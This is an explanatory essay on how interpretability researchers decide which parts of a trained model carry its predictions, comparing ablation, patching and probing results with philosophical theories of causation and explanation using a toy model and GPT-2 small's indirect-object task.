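# Which parts of a trained model carry its predictions: the tests, the criteria and their link to scientific confirmation

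## The question and the terms it needs

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. One recurring question is which parts of a model contribute to a given prediction. A language model contains millions or billions of learned numbers, and perhaps only some of them contribute when it completes a sentence correctly. Researchers look for the contributing parts by recording their activity, removing them, swapping their activity between inputs, or running the model with everything else switched off. These tests sometimes disagree, partly because "contribute" can mean several things.

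A part of a trained model is load-bearing if a correct prediction depends on it, and idle otherwise. This definition needs an account of what "depends" means, because different accounts pick out different parts of the same model. Philosophers of science face a similar problem when they try to distinguish a successful theory's working posits (the assumptions that produce its correct predictions) from its idle ones.

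### From a prompt to a prediction

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied more closely than almost any other, each token's vector has 768 numbers.

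These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and an MLP block, and each of these computes something from the current vectors and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any position in the text, after the last layer:

final vector = token embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP blocks

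An attention head moves information from one position to another. At each position, it computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors from that position and every earlier one. A function called softmax turns the comparison scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head uses these weights to average another set of vectors, called values, then multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position. If a sentence mentions Mary early, a head at the last word can put most of its weight on "Mary" and carry information about the name to the position where the model makes its prediction.

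A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block works on one position at a time. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the block's neurons. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues associate attention mainly with routing information between positions, and MLP blocks with transforming it and retrieving facts.

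After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an unembedding matrix. This gives one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then converts the logits to probabilities, so that a token's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its logit.

Since the parts add their outputs together, a logit is roughly the sum of their contributions. The sum is inexact because the model rescales the stream before the final multiplication, a step called layer normalisation. A bigger complication is that later components compute their outputs from whatever earlier components left in the stream. An early head may add almost nothing directly to the logit of "Mary" and still matter a great deal, because a later head uses its output. Removing the early head removes its own term from the sum and also changes other terms.

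### What counts as a component

A component is any learned part of a model that a researcher can single out and intervene on. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block, which gives 156 components if each head and each block counts as one. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied five newer models with two to four billion parameters. Each model had between 234 and 1,188 components when they counted heads and whole MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when they counted individual neurons. A component can also be a piece of a weight matrix or a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across many entries of a vector.

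The choice affects the verdict. An MLP block can be load-bearing for a prediction while nearly all of its neurons are idle.

### The standard test case, and how to score it

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from a single small task, indirect object identification (IOI). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used it to study GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. In the standard prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the wrong answer of interest is "John", the subject. They generated their prompts from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. The task is appealing partly because a short procedure solves it: list the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit for the task, a small set of components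 and connections that they held responsible for the behaviour. Researchers still use the task, and it is one of the six in Li and Subramani's study.

Three measures of success are common. The first is accuracy, the share of prompts that the model gets right. The second is the probability that the model assigns to the right token. The third is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name ("Mary") minus the logit of the wrong one ("John"). A difference of x makes "Mary" e^x times as probable as "John", so the model ranks "Mary" higher when the difference is positive.

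Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small over 100,000 prompts. On a single prompt, a difference of that size would make the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 99.3% of the prompts. The right name's average probability was only 49%, because many other words can follow "gave a drink to".

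A stricter test gives a lower figure. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, had GPT-2 small continue 300 IOI prompts and counted a success only if the first word was the right name. The model succeeded on 79.7% of them. The two results are compatible, because a model that continues with "the" fails the strict test but may still rank "Mary" above "John". The two tests also used different prompts, and the wording of the prompts affected the result. The model failed 93.3% of the prompts in which the object was "the keys", against 7.5% of the rest.

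Logit difference registers partial damage, but it ignores every word except the two names, so a model that produces nonsense could still score well. Accuracy would fall in that case, but it doesn't change until the damage is enough to change an answer. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses accuracy together with KL divergence, which measures how far the whole probability distribution has shifted. The weakness of KL divergence is that it also registers changes in words that have nothing to do with the task.

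### A toy model with four parts

A very small example is enough to show why the tests come apart. Suppose a model has four parts, a, b, c and d, and computes

score = a + max(b, c)

with a = 1, b = 2 and c = 2. The function max takes the larger of two numbers. The fourth part, d, is active whenever the model runs, but its output never reaches the score. The answer is right if the score is greater than 2. With everything in place the score is 3, so the answer is right. Removing a part means setting it to zero.

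| Parts removed | Score | Answer | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | right | 0 |
| a | 2 | wrong | 1/3 |
| b | 3 | right | 0 |
| c | 3 | right | 0 |
| d | 3 | right | 0 |
| b and c | 1 | wrong | 2/3 |

**Is the part necessary?** To test this, we remove the part and check whether the answer changes. Removing a changes the answer, while removing b, c or d alone does not. But removing b and c together also changes it, whereas removing d makes no difference, whichever other parts are removed with it. Removing parts one at a time can therefore show that a part matters, but not that it doesn't.

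Barez and colleagues treat necessity as a matter of degree, equal to one minus the ratio of performance after a part is removed to performance before. The necessity of a is one third if performance is measured by the score, and that of the pair b and c is two thirds. Both values are one if performance is measured by accuracy, because removing either a or the pair turns a right answer into a wrong one, so a claim about necessity has to include the measure used.

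Redundancy of the b-and-c kind occurs in real models. Chen and colleagues studied GPT-2 small on IOI and sorted the connections into each component by how they combine. In the groups they classed as OR gates, where any one input is enough, cutting one connection changed the output very little. The inputs to these gates almost always came from components with the same function, so these inputs look interchangeable.

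It can be hard to tell a part like d from a part like b. Moghadasi and Ghaderi looked for directions in GPT-2 small's residual stream that were more active when the model failed at IOI. The strongest was active on 42 of the 61 failures and only 3 of the 239 successes. It responded to the word "keys" and seemed to cause the failures on those prompts. But removing it didn't improve accuracy on the "keys" prompts, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%. They conclude that the direction correlates with failure but is not a sufficient cause on its own. That is fair, though the toy model suggests a further possibility. Nine other directions had nearly the same statistical profile, and if several of them did the same damage, removing one would change nothing. The experiment rules out that this direction causes the failures by itself, but it doesn't establish that the direction has no effect.

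**Is the part sufficient, together with some others?** This test reverses the procedure by keeping a few parts and removing the rest. Keeping a and b gives a score of 3, and so does keeping a and c. Keeping a alone gives 1, and keeping b and c without a gives 2, just short of what is needed. {a, b} and {a, c} are therefore both minimal sets that produce the right answer, and someone who finds only {a, b} has a working explanation that leaves out c. The set {a, b, d} also works, although d contributes nothing. Wang and colleagues argue that a proposed circuit can reproduce a behaviour perfectly and still be an incomplete account of it. They use a similar example, a model that runs two identical sub-circuits in parallel and needs only one of them.

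**How much does the part contribute?** One measure is how far the score falls when the part is removed. By this measure, a contributes 1 and each of the others contributes 0, which leaves two thirds of the score of 3 unassigned. Another measure is the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average gain from adding the part when the parts are added one at a time, in every possible order. It gives a, b and c one point each and d nothing, for a total of 3. Both measures are valid, but the fall in the score describes the effect of losing a part from the model as it stands, while the Shapley value divides up credit for the whole result.

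**Is the part specific to this task?** Testing this requires a second task, so suppose the toy model also has one with score a + e, where e = 2 and the threshold is the same. Removing a breaks both tasks, while removing b and c together breaks only the original one. Barez and colleagues measure specificity as the effect of a removal on the target task divided by the sum of its effects on all the tasks tested. This gives 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 for a and 2/(2 + 0) = 1 for b and c as a pair.

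High necessity with low specificity seems to be common in practice, at least for large components. Li and Subramani extracted circuits of heads and whole MLP blocks for each of six tasks, then compared how much accuracy a task lost when they removed its own circuit with how much it lost when they removed the other tasks' circuits. The difference averaged 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. Most of these circuits mattered to their own tasks, but nearly as much to the others. Circuits of individual neurons were far more specific.

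### Why the answers matter

An explanation in which d contributes to the toy model's answer is false. One in which only a and b contribute is better, but it wrongly implies that the answer will fail without b. Behaviour alone cannot settle such disputes because, as Barez and colleagues point out, two models can produce identical outputs from identical inputs through very different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut.

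Each of the four questions corresponds to a mistake a developer can make when editing a model. Suppose the developer wants to remove a behaviour, such as a dangerous capability. Deleting b alone does not remove it, because c still produces it. Deleting a removes it, but the model can then no longer do the second task. The developer has to find and delete both b and c. Real models are harder to edit than this toy model. Barez and colleagues warn that even a correctly identified mechanism does not guarantee reliable control over the behaviour.

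Whether to trust a model depends partly on how it behaves on inputs nobody has tested. GPT-2 small scores 99.3% on IOI, but Wang and colleagues' analysis indicated that it tells the two names apart by detecting which one occurs twice. If so, repeating the other name should make it err more often. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the share of prompts on which the model ranked the wrong name higher rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. The share was only 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated the subject's name instead, so the added length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these prompts by trial and error, without knowing how the model works internally.

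## When a part counts as contributing: criteria from theories of causation and explanation

Philosophers have long disagreed about when one thing contributes to another, but most of their proposals can be turned into experiments on a network. The toy model, whose score is a + max(b, c), is small enough to try each one by hand. As before, a = 1 and b = c = 2, the model answers correctly when the score is above 2, and d never affects the score.

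### Counterfactual dependence

On the simplest account, a part contributes if the result would not have occurred without it. This is called counterfactual dependence, or the but-for test in law. Many modern theories of causation start from the version the philosopher David Lewis published in 1973. In the toy model, a passes this test, and b, c and d fail it.

In the usual counterexample, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. In the version in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller 2024), they throw at the same moment and both rocks shatter it. Neither throw passes the test, because the other would have broken the bottle anyway. This is called overdetermination, when several causes are at work and each is sufficient without the others. Parts b and c overdetermine the right answer in the same way.

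*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a variant in which Suzy's rock hits the bottle first. Billy's throw is just as accurate, but the bottle has already shattered by the time his rock arrives. This is called preemption, where one cause produces the effect and prevents a backup from producing it. Most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't, yet her throw fails the but-for test too.

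The toy model becomes a case of preemption if c outputs 0 while b is active and 2 when b is removed. The score is still 1 + max(2, 0) = 3. Removing b makes c output 2, so the score stays at 3, and removing c also leaves it at 3. Single removals therefore give the same results in this backup version, where c outputs 0, as in the original, where c is fully active.

Mueller thinks this is a serious problem for interpretability, because most causal methods in the field intervene on one component at a time. He expects such methods to find the primary component in a case of preemption and miss only the backup. That is true if the backup compensates for only part of the effect of removing the primary component, but if it compensates fully, as in the toy model, these methods miss both.

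It is less clear how often overdetermination occurs in real models. Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, since the effects of components usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. A year later, Chen and colleagues reported OR gates in GPT-2 small that look like examples, though only in a small model. They identify such gates by combining two interventions, disrupting an input in a normal run and restoring it in a disrupted one. In the toy model, with a in place, disrupting b alone does not change the answer, but restoring b alone when both b and c are off corrects it. With an AND gate, disrupting one input changes the answer, and restoring only one when both are off does not correct it.

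Lewis knew that dependence was too strict a requirement, so he counted one event as a cause of another if a chain of dependences linked them. But such a chain can link two events even when the first did not cause the second. In an example Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depended on ducking, and the ducking depended on the boulder, but nobody would say that the boulder saved the hiker's life. Mueller expects that in networks the last step of a chain will generally not depend on the first, because a signal usually travels by many routes at once.

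A search that looks only for effects on the final output can miss parts that help to explain it, which Mueller illustrates with Pythia 70M, a small language model. An earlier team had published a circuit for continuing numbered lists. It included a feature, meaning a pattern of activity with a recognisable role, that promoted the next item in a sequence, but nothing in the circuit fed into this feature. Mueller reran the team's method with the feature's own activity as the target and found that features for particular numbers fed features for lists of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences. The search based on the output had left these features out.

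### Mackie's INUS condition

John Mackie's account, set out in full in 1974, drops the requirement that the result depend on the part. He defines a cause as an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the effect (INUS). Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, puts the core idea more simply: a cause is a non-redundant part of some set of true conditions that guarantees the effect.

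Removing a condition here means deleting it from the description, which leaves open whether it holds, rather than supposing it false. The set {a = 1, b = 2} guarantees a right answer, because the score is then 1 + max(2, c), which is at least 3 whatever the value of c. Deleting "b = 2" removes the guarantee, since b and c could then both be 0. So b passes, and c passes by the same reasoning with {a = 1, c = 2}. Both sets need a, so a passes too. The part d fails, because any set that guarantees the answer with d also guarantees it without d.

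Preemption causes less trouble here. In the backup version, b still belongs to the set {a = 1, b = 2}, which need not include c. The statement "c = 2" is false, so it cannot appear in any set. Strevens points out that Mackie missed this advantage of his own theory, and that Mackie concluded an event with a reliable backup was not a cause.

The definition is too permissive. Strevens gives a recipe for turning any fact into an INUS condition, and it can be applied to d. Two statements are true of the toy model: "d is active", and "either d is inactive or b = 2". Together they entail that b = 2, so with a = 1 they guarantee the right answer. Without "d is active", the remaining statements don't guarantee it, so d strictly meets the definition of a cause.

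In *Boolean Difference-Making*, Baumgartner and Falk describe a less contrived case. A city gets its power from a wind farm, if the wind blows, or from a nuclear plant. An alarm sounds whenever either installation is out of operation. A silent alarm therefore guarantees that the nuclear plant is running and that the city has power, so the silence counts as an INUS condition for the power supply even though it doesn't contribute to it. To exclude such conditions, Baumgartner and Falk list all the minimal sufficient conditions and then delete any redundant ones. They delete the silent alarm because whenever it holds, another condition on the list also holds. A model component that only monitors others, and plays no part in producing the answer, would be like the alarm.

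Strevens prefers to require that every step from the conditions to the effect follow a real causal influence. This excludes d, because no connection leads from d to the score. The requirement is a little disappointing as a definition of causation, since it presupposes the causal facts that it might have explained. That hardly matters for a network, because researchers already know every connection and want to find out which ones made a difference.

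Mueller doubts that theories of this kind would help interpretability much, because it is hard to collect evidence that distinguishes a causal rule from a strong correlation. This difficulty seems smaller when a researcher can edit the model and see which sets of parts still produce the answer.

### Strevens's kairetic account

Strevens developed the repaired version into a theory of explanation, the kairetic account, in his 2008 book *Depth*. It separates everything that influenced an event from the few things that made a difference to whether it happened. The gravity of a bystander slightly alters the path of each shard of a breaking jar, but the jar would have broken without it. The procedure runs as follows:

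1. Write down a set of true statements that entails the event, with each step of the derivation mirroring part of the causal process.
2. Delete a statement. If the rest still entail the event in this way, leave it out; if they don't, put it back.
3. Make each surviving statement as unspecific as the entailment allows. "The ball weighed 2 kg" might become "the ball weighed between 1 and 10 kg".
4. Stop when nothing more can go. The statements that remain describe the difference-makers.

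In the toy model, the researcher deletes d first and can then delete c. The statement about b must then stay, though step 3 weakens it from "b = 2" to "b is more than 1". If the researcher deletes b before c, a and c remain. The order of deletion therefore determines which of the two redundant parts, b or c, appears in the explanation. Philosophers have used similar eliminations to ask which assumptions of a scientific theory are confirmed by its success.

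One response is to count a part as a difference-maker if it survives in at least one order, so both b and c count. Strevens is more cautious about exact overdetermination. He argues that two simultaneous causes have the same description once irrelevant detail is removed, so the explanation mentions one cause without specifying which. For the toy model, the explanation would be "a is 1, and an input to the max is more than 1". He thinks this matches our uncertainty about such cases. It also seems a fair description of the model, though someone deciding what to delete would want both inputs named.

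Step 3 also needs a limit on weakening. Without one, "a rock hit the bottle" could become "a rock or a sonic boom hit the bottle", and no specific cause would survive. Strevens therefore requires cohesion, meaning that the different ways of making a statement true must be close neighbours from the standpoint of fundamental physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* reports that critics find this vague and doubt that physics can settle what counts as a neighbour. It adds that Strevens seems committed to treating Suzy's and Billy's throws as too dissimilar to combine, even if the rocks are identical and land a moment apart. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Strevens never explains how to measure cohesion or weigh it against generality and accuracy.

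These complaints also apply to networks. Whether "this head or that head copies the name" counts as one difference-maker or two depends on how similar the heads are, which the physics of the chip doesn't help us judge. A researcher would need another standard, such as whether the heads perform the same operation on the same inputs.

### Actual causation

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl keep the but-for test but change the conditions under which it applies. They describe a situation by variables and equations, much as one would describe a network. In Halpern's 2015 version of the definition, a set of variables having certain values is an actual cause of an outcome under three conditions:

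- The variables really had those values, and the outcome really occurred.
- Changing them prevents the outcome, perhaps while some other variables stay fixed at the values they actually had.
- No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

The variables that stay fixed are the witnesses (strictly, Halpern's witness also includes their values and the changed value of the cause). In Suzy's case the witness is whether Billy's rock hits, which it didn't. If that stays fixed and Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. No choice of fixed variables makes Billy's throw a cause in the same way. The first version of the definition, from 2001, also let the experimenter imagine changes to the other variables, such as Billy not throwing, and it needed extra restrictions to avoid counting Billy's throw as a cause. Fixing variables only at their actual values makes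 most of those restrictions unnecessary.

The backup version of the toy model works the same way. If c stays at its actual value of 0, removing b lowers the score to 1, so b is a cause and c is not. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found that fixing witnesses in GPT-2 small put the primary heads back above their backups in the ranking. In the original version of the toy model, c is actually at 2, and with c fixed there, removing b doesn't change the answer. Removing b and c together does, so the pair is a cause, and Halpern calls each member "part of a cause". a is a cause by itself, with no witness needed, and d belongs to no cause.

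*Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) defines a related measure, the responsibility of a cause, as 1/(1 + n), where n is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing the cause alters the outcome. In the original toy model, a has responsibility 1, b and c have 1/2 each, and d has 0. Unlike the Shapley value, which gave a, b and c equal shares, responsibility measures how close a part is to being indispensable.

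The weakness of the approach is how much computation it requires. GPT-2 small's 156 heads and MLP blocks form 12,090 pairs and more than 600,000 triples, even before counting the possible choices of witnesses. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) presents an algorithm that finds every actual cause of a network's prediction, but it searches only among the inputs, which are usually far fewer than the internal parts.

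The verdicts also depend on the choice of variables. If the causal model has variables only for the two throws and the bottle, Suzy and Billy get the same verdict. They get different verdicts once the model also records whose rock hit. Likewise, if a researcher treats b and c as one component, that component passes the plain but-for test. Halpern doesn't think anyone can prove that a definition of causation is right, and asks only that it be useful.

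### Interventions and mechanisms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises James Woodward's interventionism as the view that C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probability of E. An intervention is a manipulation that can affect E only through C. On this view, a good explanation answers a range of questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

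An intervention can change a part's value without removing the part. Raising b from 2 to 5 raises the toy score from 3 to 6, so b influences the score, even though lowering b has no effect. Changing b alone doesn't affect whether the answer is right, but it can if the experimenter holds c at 0, which Woodward's fuller definition permits. Changing d has no effect in any case.

Woodward also asks how widely a causal claim holds, which he calls its invariance. Hooke's law, for example, describes a spring until someone stretches it too far. In the toy model, only a passes every test, and even a is needed only within a range. Removing it breaks the answer when b and c are both at 2, but not once either rises above 2.

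Some critics object that Woodward's standard always favours the most detailed description, because more detail answers more what-if questions. The standard would then always rank an account of a model's neurons above an account of its heads, even for someone who only wants to know which head to remove.

Carl Craver adapted Woodward's ideas to the relation between a mechanism and its parts. His criterion, mutual manipulability, requires first that changing the part changes what the whole mechanism does, and second that changing what the whole does changes the part. A neuroscientist might damage a brain region and find that memory gets worse, then give someone a memory task and find that the region becomes active. In the toy model, d would meet the second requirement, since it becomes active whenever the model runs, but not the first. The parts b and c also fail the first requirement if the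 experimenter removes them one at a time, but meet it if the experimenter holds one at 0 and varies the other. The criterion also has a conceptual difficulty. A mechanism's behaviour partly consists of what its parts do, so it is hard to see how anyone could change the whole first and the part only as a result.

### What philosophers of interpretability make of these accounts

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that researchers should study a complex network as biologists study an organism, by dividing its behaviour into sub-functions, assigning these to parts, manipulating the parts and trying to reassemble the mechanism. Their main example is InceptionV1, an image classifier in which Chris Olah and colleagues found a circuit for detecting curves, with about 50,000 parameters across five early layers. The team traced the circuit's connections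 back to the input and used synthetic images to check that its neurons responded to curves in general and not just to certain curved objects. They then built a new circuit, setting its weights by hand to follow their explanation, and it responded to images much as the original did. This is good evidence that the proposed mechanism is enough to detect curves, but weaker evidence that InceptionV1 has no other way of detecting them, because the reconstruction does not test the rest of the network.

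Kästner and Crook consider the objection that large models are too complex for this approach, and that decades of similar work have not explained the brain. They reply that a model's parameters fall into recurring patterns, and that experimenters have complete access to a network, unlike neuroscientists studying a brain. The point about access is strong, but access does not reduce the number of combinations to test.

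Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's activity layer by layer, so correct outputs are not enough. Someone who thinks the toy model computes a + b will predict its score correctly but still be wrong about how it works.

They also adapt three conditions that a pattern of activity must meet to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property. The model must use that information, so that removing it harms performance. Inserting the pattern on the wrong input should make the model err in a predictable way. The second condition is counterfactual dependence again and has the same weakness. If b and c both carried the same information, removing either one alone might not harm performance, so each could fail the test.

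Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a model has one ideal explanation, given by its learned internal structure. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject a single true decomposition. Biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms without asking which level is the real one. Williams and colleagues would likewise judge a division of a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and control for a given purpose. The two positions partly agree, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the right level of detail depends on what the explanation is for.

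Pluralism about levels cannot settle disputes between accounts that contradict each other, however, since they cannot both be true. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two teams that gave contradictory accounts of the same model on the same algorithmic task. One standard Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose for choosing between explanations is that an explanation should be hard to vary, meaning that no small change to it improves the logarithm of its accuracy minus its complexity. Adding d to an explanation of the toy model makes it more complex and no more accurate, so d should be left out. The standard doesn't separate "a and b" from "a and c" on normal runs. If the data include runs with b or c removed, "a, together with b or c" fits better than either.

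The table applies each criterion to the original toy model, taking the right answer as the result to explain.

| Criterion | a | b | c | d | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual dependence | yes | no | no | no | Remove the part alone |
| INUS condition, with Strevens's repair | yes | yes | yes | no | Find small sets that give the right answer whatever the other parts do, then drop members one at a time |
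| Kairetic account | yes | b or c, without settling which | b or c, without settling which | no | Strip the model down in several orders and compare what remains |
| Actual causation (2015 version) | yes | as part of a cause, with c | as part of a cause, with b | no | Remove sets of parts while fixing others at their actual values |
| Interventionism | yes | yes, with c at 0 | yes, with b at 0 | no | Raise and lower the part's output while holding other parts at chosen values |
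| Mutual manipulability | yes | yes, with c at 0 | yes, with b at 0 | no | Change the part and measure the behaviour, then change the task and measure the part |

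## Evidence from observation alone: information that is present but may not be used

All of these criteria require experiments that change the model. Many studies only observe it, which takes less computation and makes it practical to check every component. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides the field's methods into those that observe a network and those that alter it. Observation can show what information a component carries, how active it is and what it seems to add to the output, but none of these findings is enough to show that a prediction depends on the component.

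### How probing works

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property of the input from a component's activity. To find out whether a layer carries information about verb tense, for example, a researcher would:

1. Run the model on thousands of sentences and record the layer's activity on each.
2. Label each sentence as past or present.
3. Train the probe to predict the label from the activity, leaving the model itself unchanged.
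4. Test the probe on new sentences.
5. Compare its accuracy with that of one or more controls.

The simplest control is to guess the most common label every time, which can score well if one label dominates. Another is the control task, introduced by John Hewitt and Percy Liang in 2019, in which the researcher gives each word a random label. A probe can then succeed only by memorising which label goes with which word. If a probe does well on this task, the success of a probe of the same design on the real task is weak evidence about the model.

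A successful probe does prove that the information is there. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, puts this in terms of mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activity h reduces uncertainty about the property Z:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property Z beforehand, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activity h is known. A probe's expected loss (its average penalty for assigning low probability to the right label) can't be lower than H(Z | h). If past and present tense are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a probe with an expected loss of 0.4 bits shows that the layer carries at least 0.6 bits of information about tense. A high loss doesn't show that the information is missing, because a different kind of probe may be able to extract it.

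A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Suppose b in the toy model varies from input to input and d always copies it. A probe could read b's value from d perfectly, although d never affects the score. Barez and colleagues add that a probe may be detecting something that is only correlated with the property, and that a flexible enough probe can perform well by exploiting noise.

*Beyond Decodability* (2026) illustrates the correlation problem with grammatical category. A probe may get a word's category right just by recognising the word. Probe accuracies are also hard to compare. In wav2vec2-base, a speech model, probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but this doesn't establish that speaker identity accounts for more of the model's activity. The paper therefore reverses the procedure and tries to reconstruct the activity from the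 properties.

### Properties that the task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether a network would encode a property that could not help with its task. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version of the task, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish the answers. They then probed these networks for tense and compared the results with those for networks trained on the same number of pairs in which tense varied.

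The probes did about equally well after past-tense training and after mixed training. For one type of network, their accuracy was 82.8% and 82.9% respectively, where chance was 50%. Probes for whether the subject and the object were singular or plural gave similar results.

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the two figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%. Both are still above chance, but the control was imperfect. Their automatic tense labels agreed with the benchmark's labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences may have been included.

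Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem with a synthetic experiment. The network's task was to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings, where it had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect the c with accuracy well above chance, though less well in smaller networks. A network with spare capacity seems to retain information that its task doesn't require, so a component that doesn't contribute to the predictions can easily pass a probing test.

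### Erasing the property

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) extended probing by erasing the property and checking whether the model's predictions changed. They studied BERT, a Google language model from 2018 that predicts words from the context on both sides. They trained a linear probe, removed the directions it relied on, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label. Then they passed the edited activity to BERT's word-prediction layer.

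One control removed the same number of random directions, because any large edit might do damage. The other gave the true value of the property back to the model and retrained the later layers. If performance recovered, the loss of that property was enough to explain the damage.

With the word to be predicted visible in the input, BERT was right about 94% of the time before any edit.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
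|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that is present but unused. Probes found them easily, yet erasing them did no harm. Part of speech did matter, since erasing it did far more harm than removing random directions. The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than the fall to 7.1% suggests, because removing 738 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors was almost as destructive.

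Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure, though they tested only six properties, too few to rule one out. They also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer use them by the last. Erasing information at one layer tests only whether later parts of the model use it. The effect of erasure also depends on the input. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, erasing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one point, slightly more than the random control did.

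Harding objects that the erasure method is both too weak and too strong. A nonlinear probe can still recover the property after erasure, and later layers might do so as well. The deleted directions may also carry other properties, and losing those could cause the damage.

Newer methods reduce the second problem. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the original method with two more precise ones. One of them, LEACE, is designed to make the smallest change that prevents every linear probe from detecting the property. In two of the three cases tested, removing random directions reduced performance more than the original method did, so the original method gave no evidence in those cases that the model used the property. Neither newer method had this result, and with both, performance recovered better when the experimenters restored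 the property. Both still target linear information, so neither fixes the first problem.

### Where decoding and influence come apart

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes on a white background. The model divides an image into patches and processes each patch as a token. It takes its answer from an extra token, called the CLS token. Huang and Chang trained probes to read the count from single tokens. They also used activation patching, which replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another.

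In the final layers, probes read the number of shapes from the shapes' tokens with over 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse, yet patching could change the answer. When Huang and Chang replaced a shape's token in a one-shape image with the same shape's token from a two-shape image, the model answered 2. The CLS token carried the count from the middle layers onwards, but patching it changed the answer only in the final layers, perhaps because it was still receiving information from other tokens before then.

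The middle-layer result is more surprising because Elazar and colleagues had assumed that a model cannot use information that a probe fails to find. Here the probes found little information, but it was enough to change the answer. In larger images, patching often moved the answer in the right direction without reaching the right count, so these tokens probably carry partial information that is missed when a probe is scored on the exact count. A weak probe result is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't use a component.

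The same question arises when researchers ask whether language models have something like beliefs. As Williams and colleagues recount, early studies used probes to read from a model's activity whether a statement was true, and one study described this as extracting the model's belief. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that the probes generalised poorly, and argued that a state must drive behaviour to count as a belief. Later researchers responded with better datasets and interventions.

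Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined one such truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model that they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of 16,384 learned features. They then ranked the features twice, first by how closely they aligned with the probe and then by a gradient estimate of how strongly they affected the answer. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although chance would give fewer than one.

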